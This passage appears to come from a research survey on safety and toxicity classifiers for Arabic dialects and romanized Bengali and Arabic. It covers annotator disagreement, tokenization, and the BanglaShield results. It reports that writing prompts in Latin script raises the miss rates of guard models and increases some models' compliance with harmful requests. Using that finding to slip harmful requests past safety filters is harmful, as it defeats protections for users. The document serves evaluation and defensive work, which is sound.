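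Dialect probably didn't cause the disagreement either. Within each dialect, contested comments were no more dialectal than the others. This fits the idea that unfamiliar dialects caused much of the disagreement in the older datasets, although MuDAS also differs from them in its task and sources. The remaining causes are mostly unclear guidelines and different values, and the votes alone can't separate the two. One Moroccan annotator labeled a third of the comments sexist and another labeled more than half, so they clearly used different thresholds.

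The only earlier Arabic dataset on this subject that kept individual votes was ArMIS, from 2022. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the same three people labelled all 964 of its tweets, which are in mixed dialects. The three annotators differed in gender and in how religious they said they were. Their judgments of misogyny differed systematically, and kappa was 0.525, almost the same as in MuDAS. With only three annotators, though, it is impossible to tell whether gender, religion or something else caused these differences.

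### Similar scores, opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, on about 1,500 comments per dialect. They compared these with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four Arabic language models, which received the definition of sexism and eight examples per dialect. The table shows macro-F1 against the majority label. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and the number of comments each system flagged across the three dialects.

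| System | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 | 0.799 | 11% | 25% |
| AraBERT | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.776 | 0.771 | 27% | 16% |
| MARBERT | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.759 | 30% | 17% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.686 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.702 | – | – |
| ALLaM | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.692 | 29% | 32% |
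| Atlas-Chat | 0.676 | 0.577 | 0.742 | 0.671 | 25% | 39% |
| Fanar | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.675 | 0.619 | 11% | 57% |
| Jais-2 | 0.677 | 0.558 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 34% | 42% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT differ by only 0.028 in macro-F1, and that difference depends on how one combines repeated runs. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist, while AraBERT missed more than twice as many sexist comments as GPT-5.6 Terra did.

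One researcher sorted 245 of these errors by type. Among 89 harmless comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, for example that Muslim women must wear the hijab. All three annotators had labeled 23 of these 35 not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. The definition in the prompt accounted for only a small part of the problem, since replacing a gender-neutral definition with the annotators' own reduced false positives by about 13%.

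The encoders had the opposite weakness. Of 73 sexist comments that both encoders missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught, 21 contained a generalization about women inside a longer story, and 20 prescribed roles for women, such as obeying and raising children. Both kinds of comment can be sexist without an insulting word. Annotators unanimously labeled 35 of the 73 as sexist.

In every dialect, the encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra got a larger share of contested comments wrong (30–45%) than unanimous ones (9–23%). A randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the majority on contested comments a third of the time, so many of these "errors" may be no worse than a human's judgment.

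For the four Arabic language models, the gap was only 7 to 13 points across all dialects. On Egyptian comments it was close to zero or reversed, because these models flagged many comments that all three annotators had called not sexist. All five language models had their lowest macro-F1 on Egyptian. Neither the mix of sexist and contested comments nor dialectness explains much of this. Since a different group of people labelled each dialect, the cause could be the comments themselves, the models' knowledge of Egyptian, or the Egyptian annotators' threshold for calling a comment sexist.

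### Three ways to train on the votes

Suppose two of three annotators call a comment sexist. Developers can turn those votes into a training target in three ways.

- **Majority label:** the target is simply "sexist".
- **Soft label:** the target is the share of votes, here two thirds.
- **One output per annotator:** the classifier has a separate output for each person and learns to predict that person's vote.

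Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If *s* is the target and *q* is the predicted probability of "sexist", then

loss = −[*s* × ln *q* + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *q*)].

| Predicted probability | Loss with the majority label (*s* = 1) | Loss with the soft label (*s* = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

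When two of three annotators agree, training on the majority label gives the lowest loss if the classifier is as certain as possible. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a prediction of two thirds and more than twice as high at 0.99. With one output per annotator, the classifier could predict 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 with a loss of about 0.01 on each output, because each prediction is close to its own target. This method works best when the same few people label everything, as in MuDAS, and it can't directly predict how a new annotator would vote.

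In MuDAS, neither alternative clearly changed how often the encoders matched the majority vote. The table shows results for all three dialects combined, including the gap between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes.

| System | Method | Macro-F1 | Average gap from the real vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | Majority label | 0.759 | 26 points |
| | Soft label | 0.773 | 24 points |
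| | One output per annotator | 0.770 | 22 points |
| AraBERT | Majority label | 0.771 | 24 points |
| | Soft label | 0.776 | 23 points |
| | One output per annotator | 0.777 | 22 points |

The small average gains from soft labels combine larger changes in opposite directions. With predictions averaged over three training runs, soft labels brought MARBERT 13 points closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved it 5 points further away on unanimous ones. For AraBERT, the changes were 11 and 4 points. Unanimous comments are more than twice as common as contested ones, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. One would expect this pattern if soft labels simply made the classifiers less certain about everything.

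Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator enabled the classifiers to identify which comments people disagree about. About 31% of the test comments were contested, so marking every comment as contested gives an F1 of 0.47. MARBERT with soft labels reached 0.49, but only by marking half of all comments as contested. With one output per annotator, the two encoders scored 0.42 and 0.36. The best AUC in any dialect for ranking contested comments above unanimous ones was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for the word-count classifier. An operator who sent human reviewers only the comments the classifier was least certain about would therefore miss many of the contested ones.

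Asking language models to guess how many annotators voted "sexist" raised GPT-5.6 Terra's macro-F1 slightly, from 0.799 to 0.809, but nearly always made the Arabic models worse. On the combined test, Fanar guessed more than three votes 958 times, although there were only three annotators.

### Should a safety classifier keep disagreement?

One technical argument for keeping the votes is that classifiers already produce a probability for each label, so the distribution of votes is a natural target (*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, 2025). The paper also attributes better calibration to soft labels, meaning that predicted probabilities match real frequencies more closely. The MuDAS results only partly support this, since predictions became less accurate on unanimous comments.

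Discarding disputed answers can also distort a test. *DisaBench* (2026) measures harms to disabled people in 525 model answers. Annotators labeled 17.5% of the undisputed answers harmful. After another person settled the 143 disputed ones, the rate for the full set was 23.6%. A benchmark that kept only the undisputed answers would have made the models look safer.

A third argument is that a majority label can hide some groups' judgments. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority called safe. But group membership does not predict an individual's view well. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' personal traits explained only 2%, or 7% with combinations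 of traits included. Predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate, which is a reason to keep each person's votes instead of guessing them from age or education.

With dialects, the outvoted annotator may be the only one who understood the text. Suppose two Lebanese annotators and one Moroccan label the Moroccan sentence that uses *ʿafiya* to mean "fire". The Lebanese annotators may read it as a garbled sentence about health and vote "safe". A majority vote then discards the only informed label, and a soft label gives it a weight of one third. It is better to have more Moroccans label the sentence.

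An output monitor must either pass an answer or stop it, but the classifier doesn't need a single label for each training text, because it can learn from the votes before the operator sets a threshold for that decision. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier trained on soft labels from more than 1,500 volunteers, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. The team didn't train a version on majority labels for comparison, so the results don't show whether soft labels helped.

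Their test also shows why the labeling and flagging thresholds have to match. A text counts as harmful in a category if at least 60% of volunteers said so, but the classifier flags any text that scores 0.5 or more. If the classifier correctly predicts that 55% of people would call a text hateful, the test records a false alarm.

A single label can still be useful when annotators agree only moderately. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled borderline requests that a strong guard model had got wrong. Their kappa was only 0.55, but training on their combined labels instead of the original ones raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, and it doesn't show whether soft labels would have done better.

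### Are severe harms less contested?

Published agreement figures by category only partly support the second part of the reply, which is that people may disagree about rude jokes but should agree about the severe harms that matter most for monitoring.

| Source | What was compared | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) | Human labels for posts in several languages | Adult content (kappa 0.71) | Hateful, offensive or neutral (0.47); scams (0.25) |
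| *IndicSafe* (2026) | People and GPT-4o, in a South Asian safety benchmark | Harmful instructions (0.71) | Misinformation (0.59) |
| *DisaBench* | Human labels for model answers | Physical harm, stereotyping | Pity (0.09); erasure (0.18) |
| *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) | People and judge models, comparing answers | Child sexual abuse material | Self-harm |

Annotator agreement is among the highest for sexual content and explicit instructions, and among the lowest for subtler harms such as pity. In Arabic too, annotators of ArabicDialectSafety agreed most on adult content and least on harassment. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) similarly found that ordinary raters of generated images tracked the severity of sexual and violent content better than that of bias.

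The low kappa for scams is partly a result of how rare they were. Raw agreement was above 97%, but if 1.35% of all labels are "scam", two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 97.3% of the time. Even if the annotators agreed on 98% of posts, kappa would be only about 0.25. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people have different ideas of what a scam is.

Even experts can disagree about self-harm. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model answers about mental health on eight aspects of safety and quality. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. Better training would not remove these differences,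 because each psychiatrist described a consistent approach in interviews. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the user talking, and the third gave more weight to culture.

These ratings used five-point scales, so the psychiatrists might still agree on which answers a monitor should block. But the result shows that answers on an easily recognized topic can be hard to judge. On user requests and social media posts, Bielik Guard detected self-harm better than hate, with an F1 of about 0.88 compared with 0.67 or less. An output classifier has to decide whether a reply to a suicidal person is dangerous, which is a different and more contested question.

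Annotators disagree even about drugs and weapons. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers on these subjects, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. *PluriHarms* can't show how much people disagree about the most clearly harmful requests, because only about 1% of its requests were meant to be unambiguously harmful. Among the rest, people disagreed most about requests of medium to high harm.

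Agreement among annotators seems to depend more on how explicit the harm is than on how severe it is. A monitor can still apply one threshold per category, but its developers should keep the individual votes and report errors on unanimous and contested texts separately. In MuDAS, the encoders missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11%, so disagreement among the annotators can't explain those misses.

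## Romanized and mixed-script text

A classifier trained on Arabic or Bengali script learns which sequences of letters tend to appear in harmful text. If someone types the same words in Latin letters, none of those sequences appear, so careful labels on native-script text may not help much. Romanized spelling also varies much more than native spelling, and people often mix it with English or French.

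### Why one word has many spellings

Arabizi has no standard spelling, so even common phrases vary widely. Keleg and colleagues cite a collection of Algerian comments with 69 spellings of the phrase for "God willing". In their own survey, speakers from five countries typed 40 to 45 everyday words per country in Arabizi. Lebanese speakers spelled each word 3.8 different ways on average and Algerians 6.6, though part of this gap is because fewer Lebanese took part.

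Vowel spellings vary more than consonant spellings, and writers can leave vowels out. "My love" may appear as *7abibi*, *7abebe*, *7bibi* or *7bbi*, where the 7 stands for an Arabic h-sound that English lacks. According to *MANorm*, Moroccans also alternate between single and double letters (*m3alam* or *m3allam*, "skilful") and run words together, so *hamdo li allah* ("thank God") can become *hamdoulillah* or *hamdollah*.

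Some differences follow national borders. The table shows the usual spellings of four Arabic letters in the survey, leaving out rare ones.

| Arabic letter | Egypt | Lebanon | Tunisia | Algeria | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| خ (as in Scottish "loch") | 5, kh | kh, 5 | 5, kh | kh | kh |
| غ (similar to a French r) | gh, 3', 8 | gh, 8 | gh, 8 | gh | gh |
| ه (h) | h | h | h | h, 8 | h, 8 |
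| ق (a deep k in standard Arabic) | 2, q | 2, or nothing | 9, g | 9, g, k | 9, g, q |

The digit 8 stands for one sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and for another in Algeria and Morocco, so a single conversion table can't work for all five countries.

These choices multiply within a sentence. If each of eight words has three possible spellings, the sentence has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Some spellings are much more common than others, and 14 of 21 Moroccans spelled the word for "thin" as *r9i9*. But if two thirds of people used the most common spelling of each word, and chose each spelling independently, only (2/3)⁸ = 3.9% of eight-word sentences would use the most common spelling throughout. Real writers are more consistent than that, but a list with one spelling per word would still miss many spellings.

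One spelling can also stand for several words. *Matar* can mean "airport" or "rain". Algerians sometimes write "heart" as *kalb*, which also means "dog", a common insult. A classifier that has learned the insult may therefore flag a love letter. Other words look like English or French ones, such as *had*, which means "this" in Moroccan Arabizi, and *bas*, which means "but" in several dialects and "low" in French.

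### How a tokenizer splits an Arabizi sentence

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually in two steps. The first step uses a fixed rule to split the text into chunks, such as words, numbers and punctuation marks. The second keeps frequent chunks whole and divides the others into smaller pieces. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that the second step never joins letters from different chunks, so a text has at least as many tokens as chunks.

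*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) gives the chunking rule for GPT-4o. The rule always separates digits from letters, which makes sense for ordinary numbers but breaks up Arabizi words. The table shows the rule applied to a harmless request from Boisnard's *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026): "Describe a normal day in Casablanca." The symbol ␣ marks a space.

| Form | Sentence | Chunks | Minimum tokens |
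|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | wassaf nhar 3adi f-Casa | wassaf · ␣nhar · ␣ · 3 · adi · ␣f · -Casa | 7 |
| Arabic script | وصف نهار عادي فكازا | The four words, each with the space before it | 4 |

The tokenizer keeps the Arabic-script word for "normal" in one chunk but splits its romanized form, *3adi*, into a space, a digit and *adi*. It splits the word for "judge", which a Moroccan might write as *9adi*, the same way, so the two words differ only in a digit, and digits appear mostly in numbers in the model's training data.

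Whether romanized text needs more tokens overall depends on the tokenizer. Boisnard counted the average number of tokens in ten parallel sentences.

| Tokenizer | English | Moroccan in Arabic script | Moroccan in Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.4 | 28.5 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |

The sample is tiny and slightly favours Arabizi. For instance, one Arabizi sentence keeps the English word "tokenization", while the Arabic version spells it in Arabic letters.

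*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports a result in the same direction from a much larger comparison, which used about 10,000 Wikipedia passages in each of 12 South Asian languages, romanized by native speakers. The table shows the number of tokens in the romanized text divided by the number in the native script, so a value below 1 means the romanized text needs fewer tokens.

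| Tokenizer | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Sarvam-30B, designed for Indian languages | 1.37 | 1.16 |

Romanized Bengali needed about a third as many tokens as Bengali script in GPT-4's tokenizer but over a third more in Sarvam's, mainly because newer tokenizers have more whole words and word parts in native scripts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an even higher ratio of romanized to native-script tokens for its own tokenizer, with 3.36 tokens per word in romanized Bengali and 2.11 in Bengali script. But it used a formal romanization scheme that people rarely follow in messages.

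These counts affect cost and speed. They are a poor guide to accuracy, as the results for BanglaShield below suggest.

### Earlier datasets of romanized abuse

For years, researchers preparing Arabic social media data often deleted Latin letters and digits as noise, which also removed the Arabizi. By 2023, four sizeable collections included Arabizi from social media and labels for offensive content.

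| Variety and source | Year | Arabizi texts | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian, Facebook | 2020 | 2,400 | 12% |
| Algerian, Facebook (Boucherit and Abainia) | 2022 | 1,415 | 61% |
| Algerian, YouTube comments about refugees and migrants | 2022 | 434 | 44% |
| Lebanese, Twitter | 2023 | 3,134 | 6% |

None of the four provided a clear test of classifiers on Arabizi. Boucherit and Abainia, for example, reported no separate score for the 16% of their comments in Arabizi.

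In 2023 researchers merged all four into a set of 7,383 texts and tested several classifiers. The two best were encoders pretrained on text that included Algerian or Moroccan Arabizi. Both reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 with all test results pooled, or 0.93 averaged over five rounds of testing. A multilingual encoder without Arabizi in its pretraining reached 0.92. A simple classifier based on word counts reached only 0.60 and found 17% of the offensive texts, whereas a simple classifier had scored 0.93 on the dialectal prompts in ArabicDialectSafety. The datasets are very different, but a classifier that relies on exact words is likely to do badly when every word has several spellings.

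The high scores did not carry over to other data. The three encoders caught between 4% and 15% of 133 hateful sentences that experts had written in Egyptian Arabizi for testing. Egyptian was not in the training data, but that is only part of the explanation, because the encoders' F1 for offensive texts was also low on Algerian news comments and song lyrics, between 0.19 and 0.26. An F1 of 0.96 on one collection is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can handle Arabizi in general.

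Work on South Asian languages began at about the same time. Urdu normally uses a form of the Arabic script, but many people type it in Latin letters. *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) created a dataset for this form because it found no existing one and almost all earlier research had dealt with English.

*Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) labelled 5,000 tweets in native script and 5,000 romanized ones. Among classifiers trained separately on each script, the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa did best. *BanTH* (2024) is larger, with 37,350 romanized texts labelled by type of hate. Its best classifiers were encoders with extra pretraining on romanized Bengali. Pretraining on romanized text also helped for Arabizi.

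All these datasets label abuse in posts and comments, so they can't test whether a classifier recognizes harmful assistance.

### The same prompts in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of romanization for safety classifiers. It uses 10,245 Bengali prompts from six existing datasets, each in three versions: Bengali script, romanized, and code-mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. A translation model wrote the romanized versions, and a program made the code-mixed ones by replacing about 40% of the words. All three versions of a prompt have the same label, so differences in topic can't explain differences in results between versions.

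Prompts labeled "safe" ask for nothing harmful. "Offensive" prompts insult or discriminate but don't request dangerous help. "Harmful" prompts request help that poses a lower or medium risk, and "severe" prompts request help that could have grave consequences. Of the 2,049 prompts in the test set, 1,351 have one of the three unsafe labels.

Kabir and colleagues tested six language models and three guard models. The table shows their miss rates.

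| System | Bengali script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM (specialized in Bengali) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Average of the six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
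| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Romanization raised the miss rate of all six language models, though barely for Gemma 4. Command A+ accounts for much of the average increase, but the average miss rate of the other five still rose from 46.6% to 58.6%. None of the six is among the strongest current models, so these figures may overstate the problem for the newest systems.

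The miss rate may be higher for romanized Bengali because the models have learned it less well. The number of tokens probably isn't the cause. GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose by more than nine points, even though it uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, which needed slightly fewer tokens for romanized Bengali than for Bengali script in tests by Arimbur and colleagues. Kabir and colleagues add that romanization removes distinctions that Bengali script makes, such as vowel length and the difference between several letters that all become *s*.

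The 47.0% for Bengali script is less reliable than the increase. The models' instructions named the four labels but did not define them. The labels also come from fixed rules that convert each source's categories. Under these rules, every prompt in one source's "mental health" category counts as harmful regardless of its content, so a model that called some of them safe may have been right.

The 314 offensive prompts count as unsafe, but Kabir and colleagues expect an assistant to answer them usefully, so an operator might want a guard to let them through. The severe prompts are a better test of the guard models, though interpreting those results requires the false-positive rate on safe prompts.

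| Guard model | Severe prompts missed, Bengali script | Severe prompts missed, romanized | Safe prompts flagged, Bengali script | Safe prompts flagged, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 36.5% | 36.9% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 16.2% | 44.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 16.4% | 51.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about three times as many severe prompts when the text was romanized. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more, but it flagged about 20 times as many safe prompts in romanized Bengali as in Bengali script, so it seems to have become more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Bengali.

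### Worse answers for two different reasons

Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts. Two other models judged whether each answer was appropriate, and a third decided when they disagreed. An appropriate answer to a harmful or severe prompt was a refusal, a safe redirection or information that reduces harm. The average share of appropriate answers was 78.3% in Bengali script, 77.0% in code-mixed text and 68.0% in romanized text.

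Some of this drop comes from models misunderstanding prompts rather than giving dangerous help. On romanized offensive prompts, which call for a useful answer, Command A+ fell from 71.0% to 25.2% and TigerLLM from 75.8% to 32.8%. Both models also complied with fewer harmful requests than before, probably because they often failed to understand them. The other four models complied with more harmful requests. For GPT-4.1 mini, compliance with harmful and severe requests rose from 44.2% to 53.0%.

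Average compliance across the six models fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.0%, although the answers got worse. The compliance figures are rough, since the first two judges agreed in only 48.2% of cases on whether a model had complied, compared with 81.9% (a kappa of 0.56) on whether an answer was appropriate. Keleg and colleagues note that models' own refusals have also proved weaker on romanized Arabic.

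Asking a model to classify a prompt before answering it helped only a little. If the model refused every prompt it had labelled harmful or severe, average compliance fell by five or six points in each form. PolyGuard and IndicGuard reduced compliance more, to below 20% in Bengali script, but they also blocked over 60% of the offensive prompts that the model should have answered.

An output classifier matters most when a model understands romanized text well enough to answer it but refuses less often. BanglaShield does not test an output classifier, because its guard models saw only the prompts. If the model also replies in romanized Bengali, the output classifier has the same spelling problem as the input filter.

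### Convert, train separately or train on everything

Developers can convert romanized text to the native script and use an existing classifier, train a separate classifier on romanized text, or train one classifier on all written forms. Kabir and colleagues compared the last two by fine-tuning MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages with 237 million parameters. The table shows macro-F1, in percent, over the four labels.

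| Trained on | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on code-mixed text | Tested on romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized text | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A MuRIL classifier trained on Bengali script lost more than half its score on the same prompts in Latin letters. MuRIL's pretraining had included romanized text, but this was not enough to transfer what the classifier had learned about safety. A classifier trained only on romanized text failed just as clearly on Bengali script.

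Training on all three forms gave the best result in every column. Part of the gain may come from having three times as many training examples, because the joint classifier had three versions of each prompt. This hardly matters to a developer, since the extra versions need no new labels.

Separate classifiers might still work where the forms are easy to tell apart, as with fully romanized text, which a program can recognize by its letters. But a sentence that combines both scripts suits neither classifier, and the one trained on romanized text scored only 34.6 on code-mixed prompts.

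Before large language models, the usual approach to Arabizi was to convert it to Arabic script, which lets developers keep their native-script classifier and its training data. But a word written in Latin letters often has several possible Arabic spellings. *Hybrid approach for transliteration of Algerian arabizi* (2018) describes a system that lists every Arabic spelling its rules allow. The word *kraht* ("I hated") has 32 candidates and *hiati* ("my life") has 16, so the two together would have 512 combinations. Choosing the wrong one could turn a message from someone in distress into nonsense.

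Later systems learn the conversion from examples. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents 2.7 million pairs of romanized and native-script text, 975,000 of them Bengali, and a small model trained to convert text in both languages.

The BanglaShield results give a rough idea of how accurate conversion would have to be. The classifier trained on Bengali script labelled 88.5% of prompts correctly in that script and 43.3% in romanized form. The joint classifier labelled 85.9% of the romanized prompts correctly. Suppose that a share *c* of prompts is converted well enough to count as normal Bengali script, and that the classifier does as badly on the rest as on romanized text. Conversion then matches joint training if

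88.5*c* + 43.3(1 − *c*) = 85.9,

which gives *c* = 0.94. The converter could garble only about 6% of prompts. This is probably too strict, because a prompt with one misspelled word is still mostly Bengali script, but it shows that conversion has little room for error.

Conversion can also discard useful information. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, while Arabizi often includes them and uses digits that differ by country. Keleg and colleagues collected Arabizi versions of 189 sentences that contained no country-specific words. Egyptian, Lebanese and Moroccan annotators recognized more than 90% of the versions written by people from their own country. Some Arabic words mean different things in different dialects, so a classifier may need these clues.

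Some research suggests that large language models make a separate converter unnecessary. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models trained mainly on English formed romanized versions of words in their middle and upper layers before producing the native script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found similar romanized forms when models converted text between scripts. According to the survey, models also represent a word's meaning in the same way in both scripts. However, only Gemma 4, of the six language models in BanglaShield, came close to classifying prompts equally well in both scripts, which suggests that this similarity does not extend to whole prompts in romanized Bengali.

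Other researchers have changed the model itself. *Nile-Chat* (2025) presents models for Egyptian Arabic that handle both Arabic and Latin script, including one with separate expert networks for the two scripts. *Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance* (2021) tested a model that builds words from single characters instead of tokens, so *7abibi* and *7bibi* share most of their input. On informal French, a version pretrained on 1% of a large web collection did about as well at grammatical analysis as a token-based model pretrained on all of it. A character-based model could therefore suit Arabizi, which has little pretraining text, but it may not do as well at safety classification.

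Training on all forms is therefore the best starting point. A developer with a good converter can add the converted text as a second input alongside the original, as BanglaVeilGuard does, so that a conversion error doesn't erase what the user wrote.

### What the BanglaShield classifier may have learned

The joint classifier, BanglaShield, had miss rates of 0.7% in Bengali script, 1.0% in code-mixed text and 0.4% in romanized text. Its macro-F1 was more than 40 points above the best language model's in all three forms. These results probably make the classifier look far better than it is.

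The first problem is that 576 of the 698 safe prompts in the test are product complaints. The original safety datasets contained few safe prompts, so Kabir and colleagues made these by inserting negative product reviews into fixed customer-service templates. In one example, the buyer is unhappy with a product's durability and asks how to get help from the seller. A rule that passed every product complaint and flagged everything else would have a miss rate of zero and classify 94% of the test prompts correctly.

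The classifier has learned more than that rule, but it wrongly flags many of the 122 safe prompts that are not complaints. All its false alarms must come from those 122, because it labelled every complaint correctly. The published F1 for the "safe" label and the miss rates imply about 17 false alarms in Bengali script and about 23 in romanized text.

| Safe prompts | False-positive rate, Bengali script | False-positive rate, romanized |
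|---|---|---|
| All 698 | about 2% | about 3% |
| The 122 that are not product complaints | about 14% | about 19% |

The higher rates better indicate how the classifier would treat ordinary questions on sensitive topics, although 122 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. The product complaints also affect the guard models' results. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 safe romanized prompts, so at least 16 of them must have been complaints.

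A second problem is that the labels follow the categories of the source datasets, so the classifier can score well by recognizing where a prompt came from. In XSafety, one of the sources, none of the test prompts is safe, and the category alone determines how severe each prompt is. The classifier labelled 91.7% of these prompts correctly in Bengali script. In LinguaSafe, which contributes many prompts with each of the four labels, it labelled 78.3% correctly in Bengali script and 72.8% when they were romanized. The classifier's 40-point lead over the language models is unfair because they had no training on these sources.

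The third problem is that the same translation model romanized both the training and the test prompts, and nobody checked the results by hand. Its spelling is probably much more regular than that of real users. A classifier that has learned one tool's spellings may fail on the thousands of other ways to spell a sentence, just as the Arabizi encoders failed on unfamiliar collections. The 84.4 for romanized text therefore likely overstates how well the classifier would perform on real messages.

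It is less clear whether the language models' miss rate on real romanized Bengali would be higher or lower than 63.4%. Natural romanization is more varied than the tool's output, but it is also closer to the web text the models were trained on. The code-mixed results have a similar weakness, because the program replaced words one by one and sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences that no bilingual speaker would write.

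Results on natural romanization would settle much of this. Several Bengali speakers from different regions could type each test prompt the way they would text a friend, and researchers could measure how often a classifier assigns all versions the same label. The test would also need harmless questions about drugs, violence and fraud in place of most of the product complaints. The harmless comments in existing collections such as *BanTH* would be an easy first check for false alarms. Testing output classifiers would also require labelled answers in romanized text.

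## How far safety training in major languages carries over

Few dialects and romanized forms have enough labelled answers to train a classifier from scratch. Developers therefore often train on English and a few other major languages and expect the classifier to work elsewhere. It often does on translated tests. However, on sentences that native speakers wrote or checked, larger guard models improved in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic.

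### The argument for transfer

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Multilingual models represent meaning in much the same way in every language.
2. The boundary that a classifier learns between safe and unsafe text lies in this shared representation.
3. The boundary therefore also works in languages that the safety training left out.

A simplified classifier shows what could go wrong. The model turns a text into a list of numbers *h*, and the classifier computes

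score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is the direction that best separates harmful from harmless English texts. Suppose Arabic texts have the same representations as their English translations, except that a constant list *d* is added to each. Every Arabic score then changes by *w* · *d*. The ranking of the texts stays the same, so the AUC does too, and the operator only needs a different threshold for Arabic. But if harmful and harmless Arabic texts differ along some other direction, *w* can't separate them, and no threshold will help.

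Models learn many languages together, and sentences with the same meaning often end up with similar representations. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue that safety does not transfer to every language, but they cite earlier studies in which one internal direction controlled refusals across several languages. Those languages had more training data than the African languages that Oppong and colleagues tested.

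### Translated training data

The most common method is to translate English safety data and copy the labels. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. About 1.47 million were machine-translated from WildGuardMix, an English dataset, and the other 430,000 came from real conversations with chatbots.

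The translations seem to have kept the labels valid. Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 texts per language, and the average quality score was 81 out of 100. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the label for its English original, with an agreement of 0.94 (1 is perfect).

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach with 1.19 million examples. Chinese makes up 27% of them, English 22% and Arabic 5%. The developers translated the data into 15 additional languages but list 119 languages and dialects as supported. For most of these, the classifier relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned before its safety training, and most have no published safety score.

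The strongest evidence for Arabic comes from the translated answers in PolyGuard's benchmark. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, from the Qwen Team's tests.

| Guard | Languages of the safety training | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | English | 74.5 | 71.8 | 44.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 17 languages | 77.7 | 72.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Mostly Chinese and English, plus translations | 78.4 | 76.8 | 77.2 |

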